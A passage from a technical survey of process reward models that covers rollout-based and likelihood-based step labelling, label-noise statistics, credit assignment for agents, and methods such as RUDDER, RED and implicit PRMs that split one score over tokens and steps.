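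OmegaPRM also reuses its rollouts. It keeps them in a tree whose nodes are partial solutions, and any rollout with a wrong answer is a new flawed solution whose first error the search can look for. To choose the next one, it computes a priority

0.5^(1 − *c*) · 0.9^(length / 500)

where *c* is the share of rollouts that succeeded from the same partial solution and the length is in tokens. A wrong rollout of 500 tokens gets a priority of 0.76 if six of the eight rollouts from that point succeeded, but only 0.49 if one did. The idea is that a PRM learns most from mistakes the generator could have avoided. A bonus for rarely visited partial solutions keeps the search from staying in one part of the tree.

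OmegaPRM's search cuts a solution into about 16 steps by length rather than by sentence or line. Luo and colleagues suspect that a PRM doesn't need meaningful step boundaries.

For the same computing budget, they obtained 15 million labelled examples, 75 times the 200,000 from the exhaustive method. Binary search over 16 pieces tests four partial solutions instead of 16, only a fourfold saving, so most of the gain presumably comes from the tree. They trained on 1.5 million of these examples. Their headline result is a rise in Gemini Pro's accuracy on MATH500 from 51% to 69.4%. A plain majority vote over 64 attempts reached 67.2%, so the PRM contributed about two points. Weighting the votes with a PRM trained on PRM800K gave 67.6%.

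Unlike Wang and colleagues, they found that soft labels worked clearly better than hard ones. On a small test set of labelled steps, a PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of the steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for one trained on hard labels.

Soft labels need more rollouts for some steps than for others. If a completer succeeds with probability *p*, the standard error of an estimate from N rollouts is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/N), which is largest at *p* = 0.5. Ma and colleagues therefore start with six rollouts and add more while the estimate is uncertain, up to a total of 32. Steps with an estimated value between 0.4 and 0.6 received 20 rollouts on average, and steps below 0.2 or above 0.8 received about seven. By the formula, 20 rollouts at *p* = 0.5 and seven at *p* = 0.1 both give a standard error of about 0.11. Using 16 rollouts for every step would give 0.125 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.075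 at *p* = 0.1.

This makes sense if errors of the same size matter equally, which is doubtful for steps on hard problems. If a valid step has a 10% chance of leading to a correct answer, there is a nearly 50% chance that all seven rollouts from it fail, and the step then looks certainly bad.

Ma and colleagues' PRM averaged 32.2% over four mathematics benchmarks, using beam search with GLM-4-9B as the generator. A PRM built on a model of the same family and size but trained on PRM800K averaged 30.1%. One of the four benchmarks, MATH500, is also listed in the paper as a source of its training problems, which makes the comparison less reliable.

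### Replacing rollouts with likelihoods

A language model assigns a probability to any text, including text it did not generate. One can therefore append the reference answer to a partial solution and compute the probability the model assigns to it, without sampling a rollout.

Royer and colleagues write I_i(*y*) for the log-probability of the answer *y* after the first *i* steps, and I₀(*y*) for its log-probability after the question alone. The simplest label is the information gain of the right answer:

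IG_i = I_i(*a*\*) − I₀(*a*\*)

This goes wrong when a step makes every plausible answer more likely, including the wrong ones. Suppose the log-probability of "13" in the pencil problem rises from −3 to −2.5 after the false multiplication, because the model can now see what sort of number to expect, while that of "14" rises from −4 to −1.5. The information gain is +0.5 and the false step looks helpful. Royer and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability of the likeliest wrong answer from that of the likeliest right one, both from a pool of sampled answers:

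NetInfo_i = max I_i(right answers) − max I_i(wrong answers)

and compute the gain as NetInfo_i − NetInfo₀. In the example, NetInfo falls from +1 to −1, a gain of −2, so the step looks harmful.

A threshold turns the gain into a label of 1 or 0. Royer and colleagues choose the threshold for each subject so that the product of the step labels matches the outcome labels as closely as possible. They leave the last step out of the product because it contains the answer. This method again assumes that a solution is right exactly when all its steps are right, so solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step will favour a threshold that labels wrong steps as 1.

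The model processes the solution once and then scores a few short answers after each step, so the compute grows in proportion to the number of steps. By the paper's count, this method processes 110 million tokens, compared with 820 million for OmegaPRM and 4.8 billion for Math-Shepherd's procedure.

Royer and colleagues found that step labels helped a PRM find errors but hardly helped it choose answers. They labelled the steps of solutions to mathematics, programming, database and medical questions and trained an 8-billion-parameter PRM on them. On ProcessBench, which tests error-finding, the PRM reached an F1 of 73.2, compared with 70.1 with plain information gain and 41.1 for the older Math-Shepherd model. But when it selected among complete solutions on seven benchmarks, its average accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 62.1% for an ORM trained on plain outcome labels. The gap was wider on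 physics problems unlike its training data, where the PRM scored 14.7% and the ORM 10.4%.

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, compare likelihoods and rollouts more directly by using the same model to label the same 80,000 solutions both ways. Their likelihood score rewards a step for making the right answer more probable and subtracts the step's average effect on four wrong answers. Labelling with this score took 84% less time and generated 98% fewer tokens than using eight rollouts per step. The resulting PRM scored 58.8 on PRMBench, a test of finding errors in steps, compared with 38.8 for the PRM trained on rollout labels.

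However, likelihoods were noisy for early steps. A rollout lets the model reason its way to an answer, while a likelihood measures the probability that the model would state the answer immediately. After one step of a long solution, the model may not yet be able to predict the answer. A hybrid that used rollouts for the first step scored slightly higher, at 60.7, and still cut the time by 70%.

### What continuation sampling needs

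All these methods need an answer that a program can check. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes open-ended tasks, which have no reference answer to compare the rollouts with. Rollouts also require a solution that can be cut into parts and a way to restart from each cut.

Restarting from an intermediate step is easy in mathematics because the problem and the text so far contain nearly everything that affects what comes next. This is less true of agents, models that act over many turns using tools such as web browsers or a computer's command line. An agent may have deleted a file, placed an order or received a reply from a user, and giving a model the transcript doesn't recreate that situation. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions caused an outcome. Of the 42 papers Zhang coded in detail, 24 address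 the fact that the same transcript can lead to different results, and 32 address the difficulty of checking intermediate steps.

Even with a perfect restart, the computation and time required would be hard to manage. Zhang cites agents that averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens on SWE-bench, a set of real software-repair tasks. By the earlier formula, labelling every turn of one such run with eight rollouts would take about 33 million tokens, plus the time to restore the software environment about 500 times.

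Agent turns are also hard to judge individually. A search that finds nothing may have been sensible given the information the agent had. An agent may form a plan, pick a tool and write its input in a single turn, so one label for the turn doesn't separate a bad plan from a badly worded query.

One response is to skip step labels. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, runs the agent several times on each task. It gives every action in a run the same advantage, which is the run's reward minus the average across the group of runs (*Contextual Credit Policy Optimization*, 2026). If one run in four succeeds, every action in it gets +0.75, even the pointless ones, and every action in the other three gets −0.25.

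Zhang proves that even an unlimited number of transcripts may not show whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a server is in one of two hidden states, each half of the time, and the agent happens to use tool A whenever the server is in the first state and tool B whenever it is in the second. Every run succeeds. A might work in both states and B only in the second, which would make A the better tool, or B might work in both and A only in the first, which would make B better. The transcripts would be the same in both cases, so no method that uses only transcripts and outcomes can determine which tool is better.

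A trainer who can restore the full state before an action can estimate the action's effect by running it and an alternative from that state and continuing both in the same way. Zhang shows that the average difference in outcome is an unbiased estimate of that effect, relative to the chosen alternative and way of continuing.

### Credit without restarts

Restoring states is often impossible or impractical, so most recent methods for agents use a substitute. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) describes some of these, GiGPO (2025) and HGPO (2026), as comparing what different runs did from the same state. If five of eight shopping runs reach the same page of search results, those runs act as rollouts from that page, and the trainer can compare the actions they took there without sampling more runs. This only works when states recur, which is common in a simulated shop and rare in a long programming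 task.

Other methods train a critic, a model that predicts the outcome from the current state. AgentPRM (2025) trains its critic by moving the prediction for each state towards the prediction for the next one, so it needs no extra rollouts. Zhang reports that this made it eight times as sample-efficient as training a PRM on sampled continuations, although errors in later predictions can spread to earlier ones. SWEET-RL (2025) gives the critic information that the agent lacks, such as the reference answer and the rest of the run. HCAPO (2026) uses a language model to write alternative continuations for each turn of a finished run. It doesn't execute them in an environment, so the credit depends on how accurately the model predicts what would have happened.

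*Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) instead uses the environment's real responses to assign credit to individual steps, and reports consistently better results than earlier methods that compare groups of runs.

The likelihood idea has also reached agents. *TRACE* (2026) divides a run at its tool calls and rewards each turn according to how probable a frozen model finds the reference answer. *IG-Search* (2026) applies a stricter test to agents that search for documents. It compares the log-probability of the reference answer given the documents the agent really found with the average log-probability given documents from searches for other questions:

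IG_t = log p(*a*\* | real documents) − average of log p(*a*\* | random documents)

If the real documents raise the probability of the right answer from 2% to 40%, the credit for the search is log 20, or about 3. The random documents have a similar distribution of lengths, so a search gets no credit merely for adding text.

*Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses such gains during data collection to decide which partial runs to extend under a fixed search budget. It reports that runs with a correct final answer had accumulated much larger gains than failed ones. This is evidence that total gain predicts whether a run succeeds, but it is weaker evidence about any single search, since a run can have a large total gain and still contain useless turns.

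## Errors in labels made from continuations

A label computed from rollouts depends on both the step and what the completer does after it. The completer may reach the right answer despite a wrong step, so the step is marked right (a false positive). It may also fail after a right step, so the step is marked wrong (a false negative).

### How a completer mislabels a step

*Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the labelling error comes from the completer's strength. The problem is to find the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares that differ by 133. The partial solution correctly sets up (x + y)(x − y) = 133, but then wrongly factors 133 as 13 × 10, giving x + y = 13 and x − y = 10. A weak completer solves these equations, gets x = 11.5 and ends with a wrong answer. A strong completer uses the requirement that x be a whole number to correct the factors to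 19 × 7, and reaches the right answer, 205. The strong completer's rollout therefore gives the false factorisation a hard label of 1, whereas the weak completer's rollout correctly counts against it.

Some wrong steps don't need repairing, because the answer doesn't depend on them, like the false statement in the face-mask problem. The completer can also guess. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, and at least one of eight guesses is right 90% of the time, even if the step before them is wrong. *Athena* turns multiple-choice questions into open ones before sampling solutions, to reduce guessing.

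A correct step can be labelled wrong (a false negative) when something goes wrong later, such as an arithmetic slip twenty lines on or a method the completer cannot carry through. A faulty answer key also causes false negatives, because correct rollouts then count as failures and every step looks wrong. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that adding synthetic mathematics problems to their training data made the PRM much worse, and they suspected faulty keys and unsolvable problems.

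### More rollouts, fewer false negatives, more false positives

How often each error occurs in hard labels follows from a short calculation. Let *p* be the step value and *K* the number of rollouts. One rollout fails with probability 1 − *p*. The rollouts are independent samples from the same partial solution, so all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. The hard label is 0 only in that case, which gives

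P(hard label = 1) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

This is also the success rate of Setlur and colleagues' prover with *K* attempts. A hard label from many rollouts therefore indicates whether a solver much stronger than the completer could still reach the answer.

Suppose the completer repairs a wrong step 5% of the time and succeeds from a valid step on a hard problem 30% of the time. The last column of the table gives the labels' accuracy if three-quarters of all steps are like the valid one and the rest are like the wrong one.

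| Rollouts | Wrong step marked right | Valid step marked wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 70% | 46% |
| 4 | 19% | 24% | 77% |
| 8 | 34% | 6% | 87% |
| 16 | 56% | 0.3% | 86% |
| 64 | 96% | about 0 | 76% |

Going from 8 to 64 rollouts removes the remaining false negatives but also gives nearly every wrong step a positive label. At 64 rollouts, the labels are hardly more accurate than marking every step correct, which would score 75%. With enough rollouts, any step from which success is possible gets a hard label of 1.

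A step gets a hard label of 1 exactly half the time when its value is *p* = 1 − 0.5^(1/*K*), which is 16% for four rollouts, 8% for eight and 1% for 64. The number of rollouts therefore sets a blurred threshold on the step value, and a trainer who runs more rollouts lowers it, perhaps without meaning to.

*Math-Shepherd* reports a small check that fits this pattern. The researchers labelled 160 steps of GSM8K solutions by hand and compared the hard labels with their own. With LLaMA2-70B as the completer, 86% of the labels agreed at four rollouts. Agreement fell as they added rollouts, and they suspected that false positives were the cause. GSM8K problems are easy for such a completer, so accuracy should peak early. If valid steps have a value of 80%, four rollouts mislabel only about one valid step in 600, so further rollouts would mostly add false positives.

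With only 160 steps in the sample, the 86% has a standard error of nearly three points, so the 85% that the researchers measured for a completer with 13 billion parameters is not meaningfully lower. Both figures are well above the 75% they got from a simple rule that compares each step with the steps of a reference solution.

In the same check, soft labels, unlike hard ones, moved closer to the human labels as the number of rollouts grew. On easy problems, the step value tends to be high after a right step and low after a wrong one, so measuring it more precisely also makes the label a better indicator of whether the step is right. Elsewhere, the paper states that annotation quality rises with the number of rollouts, but this is true only of its soft labels.

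### How much a few successes prove

A hard label is the same whether one of 16 rollouts succeeds or all 16 do. In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculate how much weaker the evidence from a single success is. They studied a dataset of reasoning about images, with 16 rollouts per step. Only 3.57% of its 3.17 million steps had a label of 0, and the average soft label was 0.857.

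A positive label is called a pseudo-positive if the step's true value is below a chosen threshold. Given a prior distribution for the values, Bayes' rule turns the number of successful continuations into a probability that the label is a pseudo-positive. If the prior is uniform between 0 and 1 and the threshold is 0.2, a positive label based on one success in 16 continuations has an 88% probability of being a pseudo-positive. The probability falls to 24% with four successes and to 0.3% with eight.

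Requiring more successes for a positive label can reject valid steps, because "pseudo-positive" here means that a step has a low value, and a valid step can have a low value. The reduction modulo 7 is valid but its value is only 10%, so a stricter rule would reject it more often. When Li and colleagues required two or three successes, the PRMs they trained got worse, and they suspected that the stricter labels marked valid steps on hard problems as wrong.

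### Where the first error lands

Many trainers use rollouts to find the first wrong step in a solution. A false negative on a valid step places the first wrong step too early, while a false positive on the actual first wrong step places it too late or makes the whole solution look sound.

Ding and colleagues measured these shifts on ProcessBench. They used four small open models from the Llama and Qwen families as completers, with eight rollouts per step, and took the first step from which all eight failed as the predicted error. They then compared the mistakes with a measure they call self-confidence:

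SC(*q*) = the probability that the completer answers question *q* correctly, starting from the question alone

This is V before the first step, in the notation of the earlier sections. Ding and colleagues estimated it by having the completer answer each question 16 times and counting the right answers. The name is slightly misleading, because the measure is unrelated to any confidence expressed in the model's answers.

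Errors placed too early were concentrated on questions with low self-confidence, which are hard for the completer. The formula for the hard label shows why. Suppose five valid steps precede the real error. If each has a value of 30%, the chance that at least one of them gets a label of 0 is 26%. If each has a value of 10%, the chance is 94%. A labelling procedure that stops at the first 0 then never reaches the real error. The risk is higher in long solutions, because all eight continuations could fail at each additional valid step.

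Errors placed too late depended more on the completer. For the stronger Qwen model, they were concentrated on questions with high self-confidence, where the model can often correct a mistake it has been given, while for the Llama model they were spread more evenly. The pencil solution, where the hard labels put the error one step late, is typical of what Ding and colleagues found on high-confidence questions. When the labels misplaced an error, they usually put it too late, and small displacements were more common than large ones.

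In total, 56.2% of the samples were mislabelled with Llama-3.1-8B as the completer and 51.8% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In these figures, an error placed one step late counts the same as an error missed altogether, so the labels can still help someone who only needs to know roughly where a solution goes wrong. They are less suitable for a PRM meant to recognise a false identity when it appears, because the identity itself often gets a positive label and a valid deduction from it gets the negative one.

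Overall, labels were more often right on high-confidence questions, even though strong completers repair more mistakes there. Flawed solutions with every step labeled correct were among the errors that became rarer. A plausible reason is that nothing remains to be worked out after the last step, so its label is practically the outcome label. A solution that passes every step therefore usually has a right answer, and on easy questions a right answer is more likely to come from sound reasoning. When a right answer comes from flawed reasoning, sampling cannot help much. Ding and colleagues list flawed solutions with right answers as noise that their method, which selects and reweights labels by self-confidence, does not remove.

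### Agreement with human labels

Two papers compared hard labels with the human labels of PRM800K and got rather different results. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* used seven Qwen2.5 models as completers on a subset of the PRM800K test data. *Athena* used four models, with eight rollouts per step, on solutions to 50 randomly chosen problems.

| Completer | Test data | Agreement with people |
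|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, four versions with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters | test subset | 64.6–66.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | test subset | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | test subset | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | test subset | 63.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 50 problems | 78.2% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 50 problems | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 50 problems | 83.4% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 50 problems | 84.7% |

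In the first comparison, the largest completer did slightly worse than a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. The paper concludes that rollout labels deviate from human judgement regardless of the completer's ability or the number of rollouts. In the second comparison, the larger models did better, as in *Math-Shepherd*.

The mix of right and wrong steps probably explains part of the gap of nearly 20 points. *Athena* counts 76% of the labels in PRM800K as good, 12% as neutral and 12% as bad. If the 50 problems were typical, marking every step right would match the human labels 76% of the time, or 88% if neutral steps count as right. Wrong steps were far more common in the other test set. The paper's accuracies and F1 scores for that set are compatible only if between about 40% and 60% of the steps were wrong, so giving every step the same label would score at most about 60%.

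Neither set of figures is impressive by this standard, but accuracy alone slightly understates how useful rollouts are, because marking every step as correct finds no errors.

The F1 scores also suggest that completers with similar accuracy make opposite mistakes. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged steps that are wrong and the share of wrong steps that are flagged. If the scores measure detection of wrong steps, the labels from the 32-billion-parameter model flagged at most slightly more than half of the wrong steps, while those from the smallest mathematics model flagged at least two-thirds of them but also rejected more than a third of the valid steps. One would expect this pattern if the larger model repairs more mistakes and the smaller one fails more often after a valid step.

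It would also explain why a stronger completer helps in one study and not in another. A stronger completer helps when most labelling errors are false negatives, because it removes them. Mistral-7B is weak at competition mathematics, so replacing it with a model ten times its size helps. The Qwen2.5 models are already good at these problems, so a stronger completer mostly replaces false negatives with false positives. Ding and colleagues reach a similar view from their own data, that the completer's ability has to match the difficulty of the problem.

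Reasoning models write long solutions and check their own work, so as completers they can recover from a wrong step and cause it to be labeled correct. When *Athena* used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, as the completer, over 98% of all steps were labeled correct. The model recovered from most of the wrong steps it was given, so the labels contained almost no information about which steps were wrong. That test was preliminary, but self-checking has since become standard in strong models, and there is little reason to expect better labels from them.

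The ideal completer for labelling would make no mistakes of its own and would never correct the steps it was given. Every valid step would then have a value of 100%, and every wrong step that affects the answer would have a value of 0%. Training models to get right answers makes them less likely to make mistakes, but also more likely to correct the steps they are given.

### Unbiased for value, biased for correctness

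Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* that the error in rollout estimates comes mainly from variance, the scatter that results from using few samples. They find no bias, meaning error that would not average out with more samples. This seems to contradict the finding that labels deviate from human judgement at any number of rollouts.

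Their argument is standard statistics. The number of successes in *K* rollouts follows a binomial distribution, so the soft label equals *p* on average. Its standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*), as before, which for eight rollouts gives:

| Step value | Standard error of the soft label |
|---|---|
| 5% or 95% | 8 points |
| 10% or 90% | 11 points |
| 30% or 70% | 16 points |
| 50% | 18 points |

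A step from which the completer succeeds half the time can easily get a soft label of 0.3 or 0.7. Sun and colleagues prove that no other unbiased estimate made from the same rollouts has a smaller variance. A more precise estimate therefore requires more rollouts or other information. Sun and colleagues use rollouts from the following step, which in their simulation improves the estimate about as much as 25% more rollouts would.

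The scatter is a bigger problem for advantages, because an advantage is the difference between two estimates and contains the errors of both. The false multiplication 3 × 12 = 38 lowers the completer's chance of success from 90% to 60%. With eight rollouts before the step and eight after it, the estimated change of −30 points has a standard error of 20 points. The reduction modulo 7 raises the chance from 4% to 10%, and the standard error of this 6-point gain is about 13 points, so a trainer would often conclude that the valid step did harm. A trainer would need about 130 rollouts on each side of the multiplication to reduce its standard error to 5 points.

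So variance is a real problem. But Sun and colleagues measure the error against the step value, while the comparisons with PRM800K and ProcessBench measure it against step correctness. Write *c* for correctness, which is 1 for a right step and 0 for a wrong one. The average squared difference between a soft label and *c* has two parts:

average squared error = (*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*) / *K*

The first part is the squared bias and doesn't contain *K*. The second is the variance, which shrinks as *K* grows.

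| | Reduction modulo 7 | 3 × 12 = 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, *c* | 1 | 0 |
| Step value, *p* | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Squared bias | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Variance with 8 rollouts | 0.011 | 0.030 |
| Variance with 64 rollouts | 0.001 | 0.004 |

For these two steps, variance makes up 1% and 8% of the total error at eight rollouts. Removing it would still leave both estimates on the wrong side of one half. Both findings are right because the soft label is an unbiased estimate of step value but a biased estimate of step correctness. The size of the bias depends on the problem and the completer. It is small for easy problems with a completer that rarely repairs mistakes, which is roughly the situation in which the soft labels of *Math-Shepherd* kept getting closer to the human labels.

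In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) also distinguish PRMs from value models, which predict whether a solution will reach the correct answer. They argue that training a PRM on rollout labels trains it partly as a value model.

Which error deserves more attention depends on what the labels are for. Sun and colleagues want to select promising solutions and partial solutions, so the step value is a sensible target, and more rollouts improve the labels, though they take a lot of compute. For finding mistakes, more rollouts help only until the variance is small compared with the bias. For the two steps in the table, it is already small at eight rollouts.

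A hard label marks a step as correct if at least one of *K* rollouts from it reaches the correct answer. On average, the label equals 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, where *p* is the step value, the probability that a single rollout succeeds. This average is higher than *p* whenever *K* is greater than 1 and *p* is neither 0 nor 1. It also changes with *K*, so labels made by the same completer with 8 and with 64 rollouts measure different quantities, and a PRM trained on a mixture of them receives contradictory labels for similar steps.

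## Splitting one score over tokens and steps

Splitting methods divide a single score among tokens or steps and need no rollouts. The score may come from an answer key or from a reward model trained on people's preferences, so splitting also works for essays and conversations.

### Credit as a change in prediction

The idea comes from research on games in which a reward arrives long after the actions that earned it. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, trained a network on finished games to predict the return, meaning the total reward of the whole game, from every point along the way. The credit for a step is the change in this prediction:

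c_t = g(first *t* steps) − g(first *t* − 1 steps)

where g is the prediction. In the Atari game Bowling, where the reward came only at the end, this moved the credit to the moments when the player steered the ball.

The same calculation works for text. Suppose a model is asked how many pencils are in three boxes of 12, and it answers with the five tokens "3 × 12 = 38". The answer is wrong, so the return is 0. The table shows the chance of a right answer that two invented predictors might estimate after each token.

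| Token | Predictor A | Credit from A | Predictor B | Credit from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before the first token) | 0.80 | | 0.80 | |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| × | 0.90 | +0.10 | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| 12 | 0.95 | +0.05 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| = | 0.95 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 38 | 0.10 | −0.85 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| **Sum of credits** | | **−0.70** | | **−0.70** |

When the credits are summed, the intermediate predictions cancel, as the intermediate values do with advantages, leaving the last prediction minus the first. RUDDER also adds a final correction equal to the true return minus the last prediction, here −0.10. The starting prediction, the credits and the correction then sum to 0.80 − 0.70 − 0.10 = 0, the original return.

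Predictor A correctly puts the blame on "38". Predictor B puts most of it on the multiplication sign, perhaps because multiplication problems often went wrong in its training data. Once the correction is included, both sets of credits have the same total, for this answer and any other. A policy that earns the highest average total under one set therefore also earns it under the other and under the original reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove this for every redistribution that keeps the totals, however bad its individual credits are. The result applies even to an equal split. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one such method, IRCR, which spreads the return uniformly over all the steps.

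The predictor's quality affects how fast a policy learns. If every prediction equals the true expected return, a step's credit is the difference between two successive step values, and the expected reward after that step is zero. A learner can then judge an action by its average immediate credit, without waiting for the game to end. A learner that did this with predictor B would learn to avoid multiplication signs.

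Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that redistribution can create such spurious rewards. To limit this, they used an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence in order and keeps a memory of it. Its errors at neighbouring steps tend to be similar, so they mostly cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the next. They also describe a problem they call explaining away, in which a network predicts the return from later states, and the earlier action that caused the return gets no credit. In a written solution, for example, a network can predict failure from the closing sentence "so there are 38 pencils" without using the multiplication that came before it.

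Adding RUDDER to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, raised the final score in 29 of 52 Atari games and lowered it in the other 23. The gains were largest in games with long delays.

### A verifier's falling confidence

Lu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *AutoPSV*, used changes in prediction to label reasoning steps. They trained a verifier on solutions marked only by their final answers, but asked it for a prediction after every step, with the final result as the target each time. Its output *f* for a partial solution therefore approximates the chance that such a solution ends correctly. The label for the next step depends on the relative change:

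Δ_t = ( *f*(first *t* + 1 steps) − *f*(first *t* steps) ) / *f*(first *t* steps)

If the confidence falls by half or more, AutoPSV marks that step and every later step as wrong. Predictor A's confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.10 at "38", a relative change of −89%.

Lu and colleagues tested this on calculation errors, where the two sides of an equation don't match. A threshold of −50% caught 90% of the errors with a precision of 85%, and a stricter threshold of −90% caught 80% with a precision of 94%. These are good results, but simple arithmetic checks can also find this kind of error. The relative threshold may work less well on hard problems, because a fall from 8% to 3% counts as much as one from 80% to 30%, and a small error in the verifier's estimate could produce the first.

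The labels take little compute to produce. For an average GSM8K solution, the verifier processes 127 tokens, while labelling by rollouts processes 2,808. For MATH, the figures are 273 and 21,626. Verifiers trained on the two kinds of label were within 1.2 points of each other in accuracy when picking one answer out of five, for all three generators and both datasets.

Unlike rollouts, a trained verifier can also label solutions to problems without a known answer. Adding 7,000 such problems raised accuracy in selecting among Mixtral's GSM8K answers from 76.0% to 78.2%.

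However, the step labels contain only what the outcome verifier has already learned. When Lu and colleagues trained a new model on the step labels alone, it was slightly worse at selecting answers than the verifier that produced the labels (71.4% against 74.1% for Mixtral). If the verifier has learned to treat a false mathematical identity as correct, its confidence does not fall at a step that uses the identity, and the step gets a positive label.

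### Dividing a preference score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has no right answers to check. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score, and the language model learns to produce high-scoring responses. The last token normally receives the whole score.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, noticed that such a reward model already computes an internal state after every token, and that its scoring layer can be applied to any of these states. They therefore took an existing reward model R, without retraining it, and credited each token with the change in score:

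c_t = R(*x*, *y*₁ … *y_t*) − R(*x*, *y*₁ … *y*_{t−1})

Here *x* is the prompt and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the tokens of the response. The credits sum to the score of the whole response minus the score of the prompt alone. The prompt's score is the same for every response to it, so subtracting it doesn't change how the responses rank. In the paper's example, someone asks whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse, and "Yes" receives most of the credit for an affirmative answer.

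The formula is the same as RUDDER's, but unlike RUDDER's predictor, R is not trained to forecast the final score from a partial response. AutoPSV's verifier was trained on partial solutions, while a preference reward model is trained only on complete responses. It may score a fragment such as "Yes, Walter Elias" low simply because it breaks off, and the tokens that finish the sentence would then get credit for finishing it.

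The exact sum also means that any bias in the total ends up on some of the tokens. Suppose a reward model scores a correct answer 1.0, and scores the same answer 1.3 when a polite closing sentence is added. RED's credits for the closing sentence then add up to +0.3, whether or not the sentence is useful. If the reward model gives longer answers higher scores just for their length, the extra tokens receive the added credit.

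Li and colleagues trained three models on Nectar, a dataset of ranked responses, and had GPT-4 compare each trained model with its starting version. The win and loss columns are percentages.

| Model | Reward score, PPO | Reward score, PPO with RED | Wins / losses, PPO | Wins / losses, PPO with RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1.46 | 3.48 | 33.5 / 31.5 | 59.5 / 20.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 3.97 | 5.63 | 38.0 / 25.5 | 44.5 / 31.5 |
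| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.16 | 4.50 | 28.5 / 22.0 | 33.5 / 28.5 |

RED raised the reward model's score in every case. In GPT-4's judgments, it greatly improved LLaMA-7B, the oldest of the three models. For the two newer models, it raised wins and losses about equally, so the margin between wins and losses hardly changed. Part of the higher reward score apparently reflects qualities that raise only the reward model's score.

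Another method, attention-based credit (ABC, 2024), divides the score according to the reward model's attention weights, which measure how strongly the model draws on each token. In Li and colleagues' test on Nectar, ABC did worse than PPO without splitting; with LLaMA-7B, its reward score was −0.43, compared with 1.46 for PPO. Li and colleagues suspect that attention doesn't capture what a token contributes. One reason may be that the weights have no sign. A reward model can attend closely to a false date because it lowers the score, but if the whole response scores well, a proportional split gives the date a large positive credit.

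SCAR (2025) splits the score among segments using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint profit. As Zhang explains, a segment's credit is how much adding it changes the score, averaged over every order in which the segments could be added. Twenty segments have about a million possible subsets, so SCAR estimates the average from a sample.

### Sentences before tokens

Chen, Zhu and colleagues questioned whether finer credit is better in *S2T-RLHF* (July 2026). People express preferences about whole responses and judge them by properties of sentences, such as whether a claim is correct or a refusal is appropriate. Chen and colleagues argue that splitting a noisy score directly among hundreds of tokens amplifies the noise.

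Their method first divides the score among sentences. It replaces one sentence at a time with alternative versions and records how the score of the whole response changes, so the reward model always reads a complete text. From these changes it computes a positive utility *u* for each sentence, using a bargaining formula that keeps important sentences from being crowded out. Sentence *i* then receives

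r_i = R · *u_i* / (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … )

and a small network divides this amount among the tokens of the sentence, with weights that are never negative and sum to 1.

If a response has a score of 2 and its two sentences have utilities of 3 and 1, the sentences get credits of 1.5 and 0.5. Since all the utilities and weights are positive, every sentence's credit has the same sign as the total score. A false sentence in a response with a positive score can get a small credit but never a negative one, so the credits measure relative influence and cannot be used to label which sentences are wrong.

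The method looks better as a way to stabilise training. In experiments with Gemma-2-9B, token-only splitting was more prone to early instability under aggressive training settings, while sentence-level splitting stayed comparatively stable. GPT-4o-mini preferred the full method's responses to ABC's in 51.5% of comparisons and ABC's in 38.0%. Against the token-only variant, the full method won about 49% of comparisons and lost 42%.

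### A process reward model hidden in an outcome reward model

The most elegant splitting method builds the division into the reward model itself. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, start with two copies of a language model. One copy, the reference model π_ref, stays frozen. They train the other, π_θ, so that the following quantity is high for right solutions and low for wrong ones:

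r(*y*) = β · log( π_θ(*y*) / π_ref(*y*) )

Here *y* is a whole solution and β is a constant, 0.05 in their experiments. This is an ORM, since it learns only from outcome labels. But a language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens, so the logarithm turns the score into a sum:

r(*y*) = Σ_i β · log( π_θ(*y_i* | earlier tokens) / π_ref(*y_i* | earlier tokens) )

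Every token therefore has its own share of the score. If the reference model assigns "38" a 10% chance after "3 × 12 =" and the trained model assigns it 1%, that token's share is 0.05 · log 0.1, or about −0.12. The reward for a step is the sum of its tokens' shares. Yuan and colleagues call the result an implicit PRM.

The partial sums have a meaning too. Let *q_t* be the sum over the first *t* tokens, *p* those tokens, and *z* a possible continuation. Averaged over continuations by the reference model, the probability ratio for the whole text is

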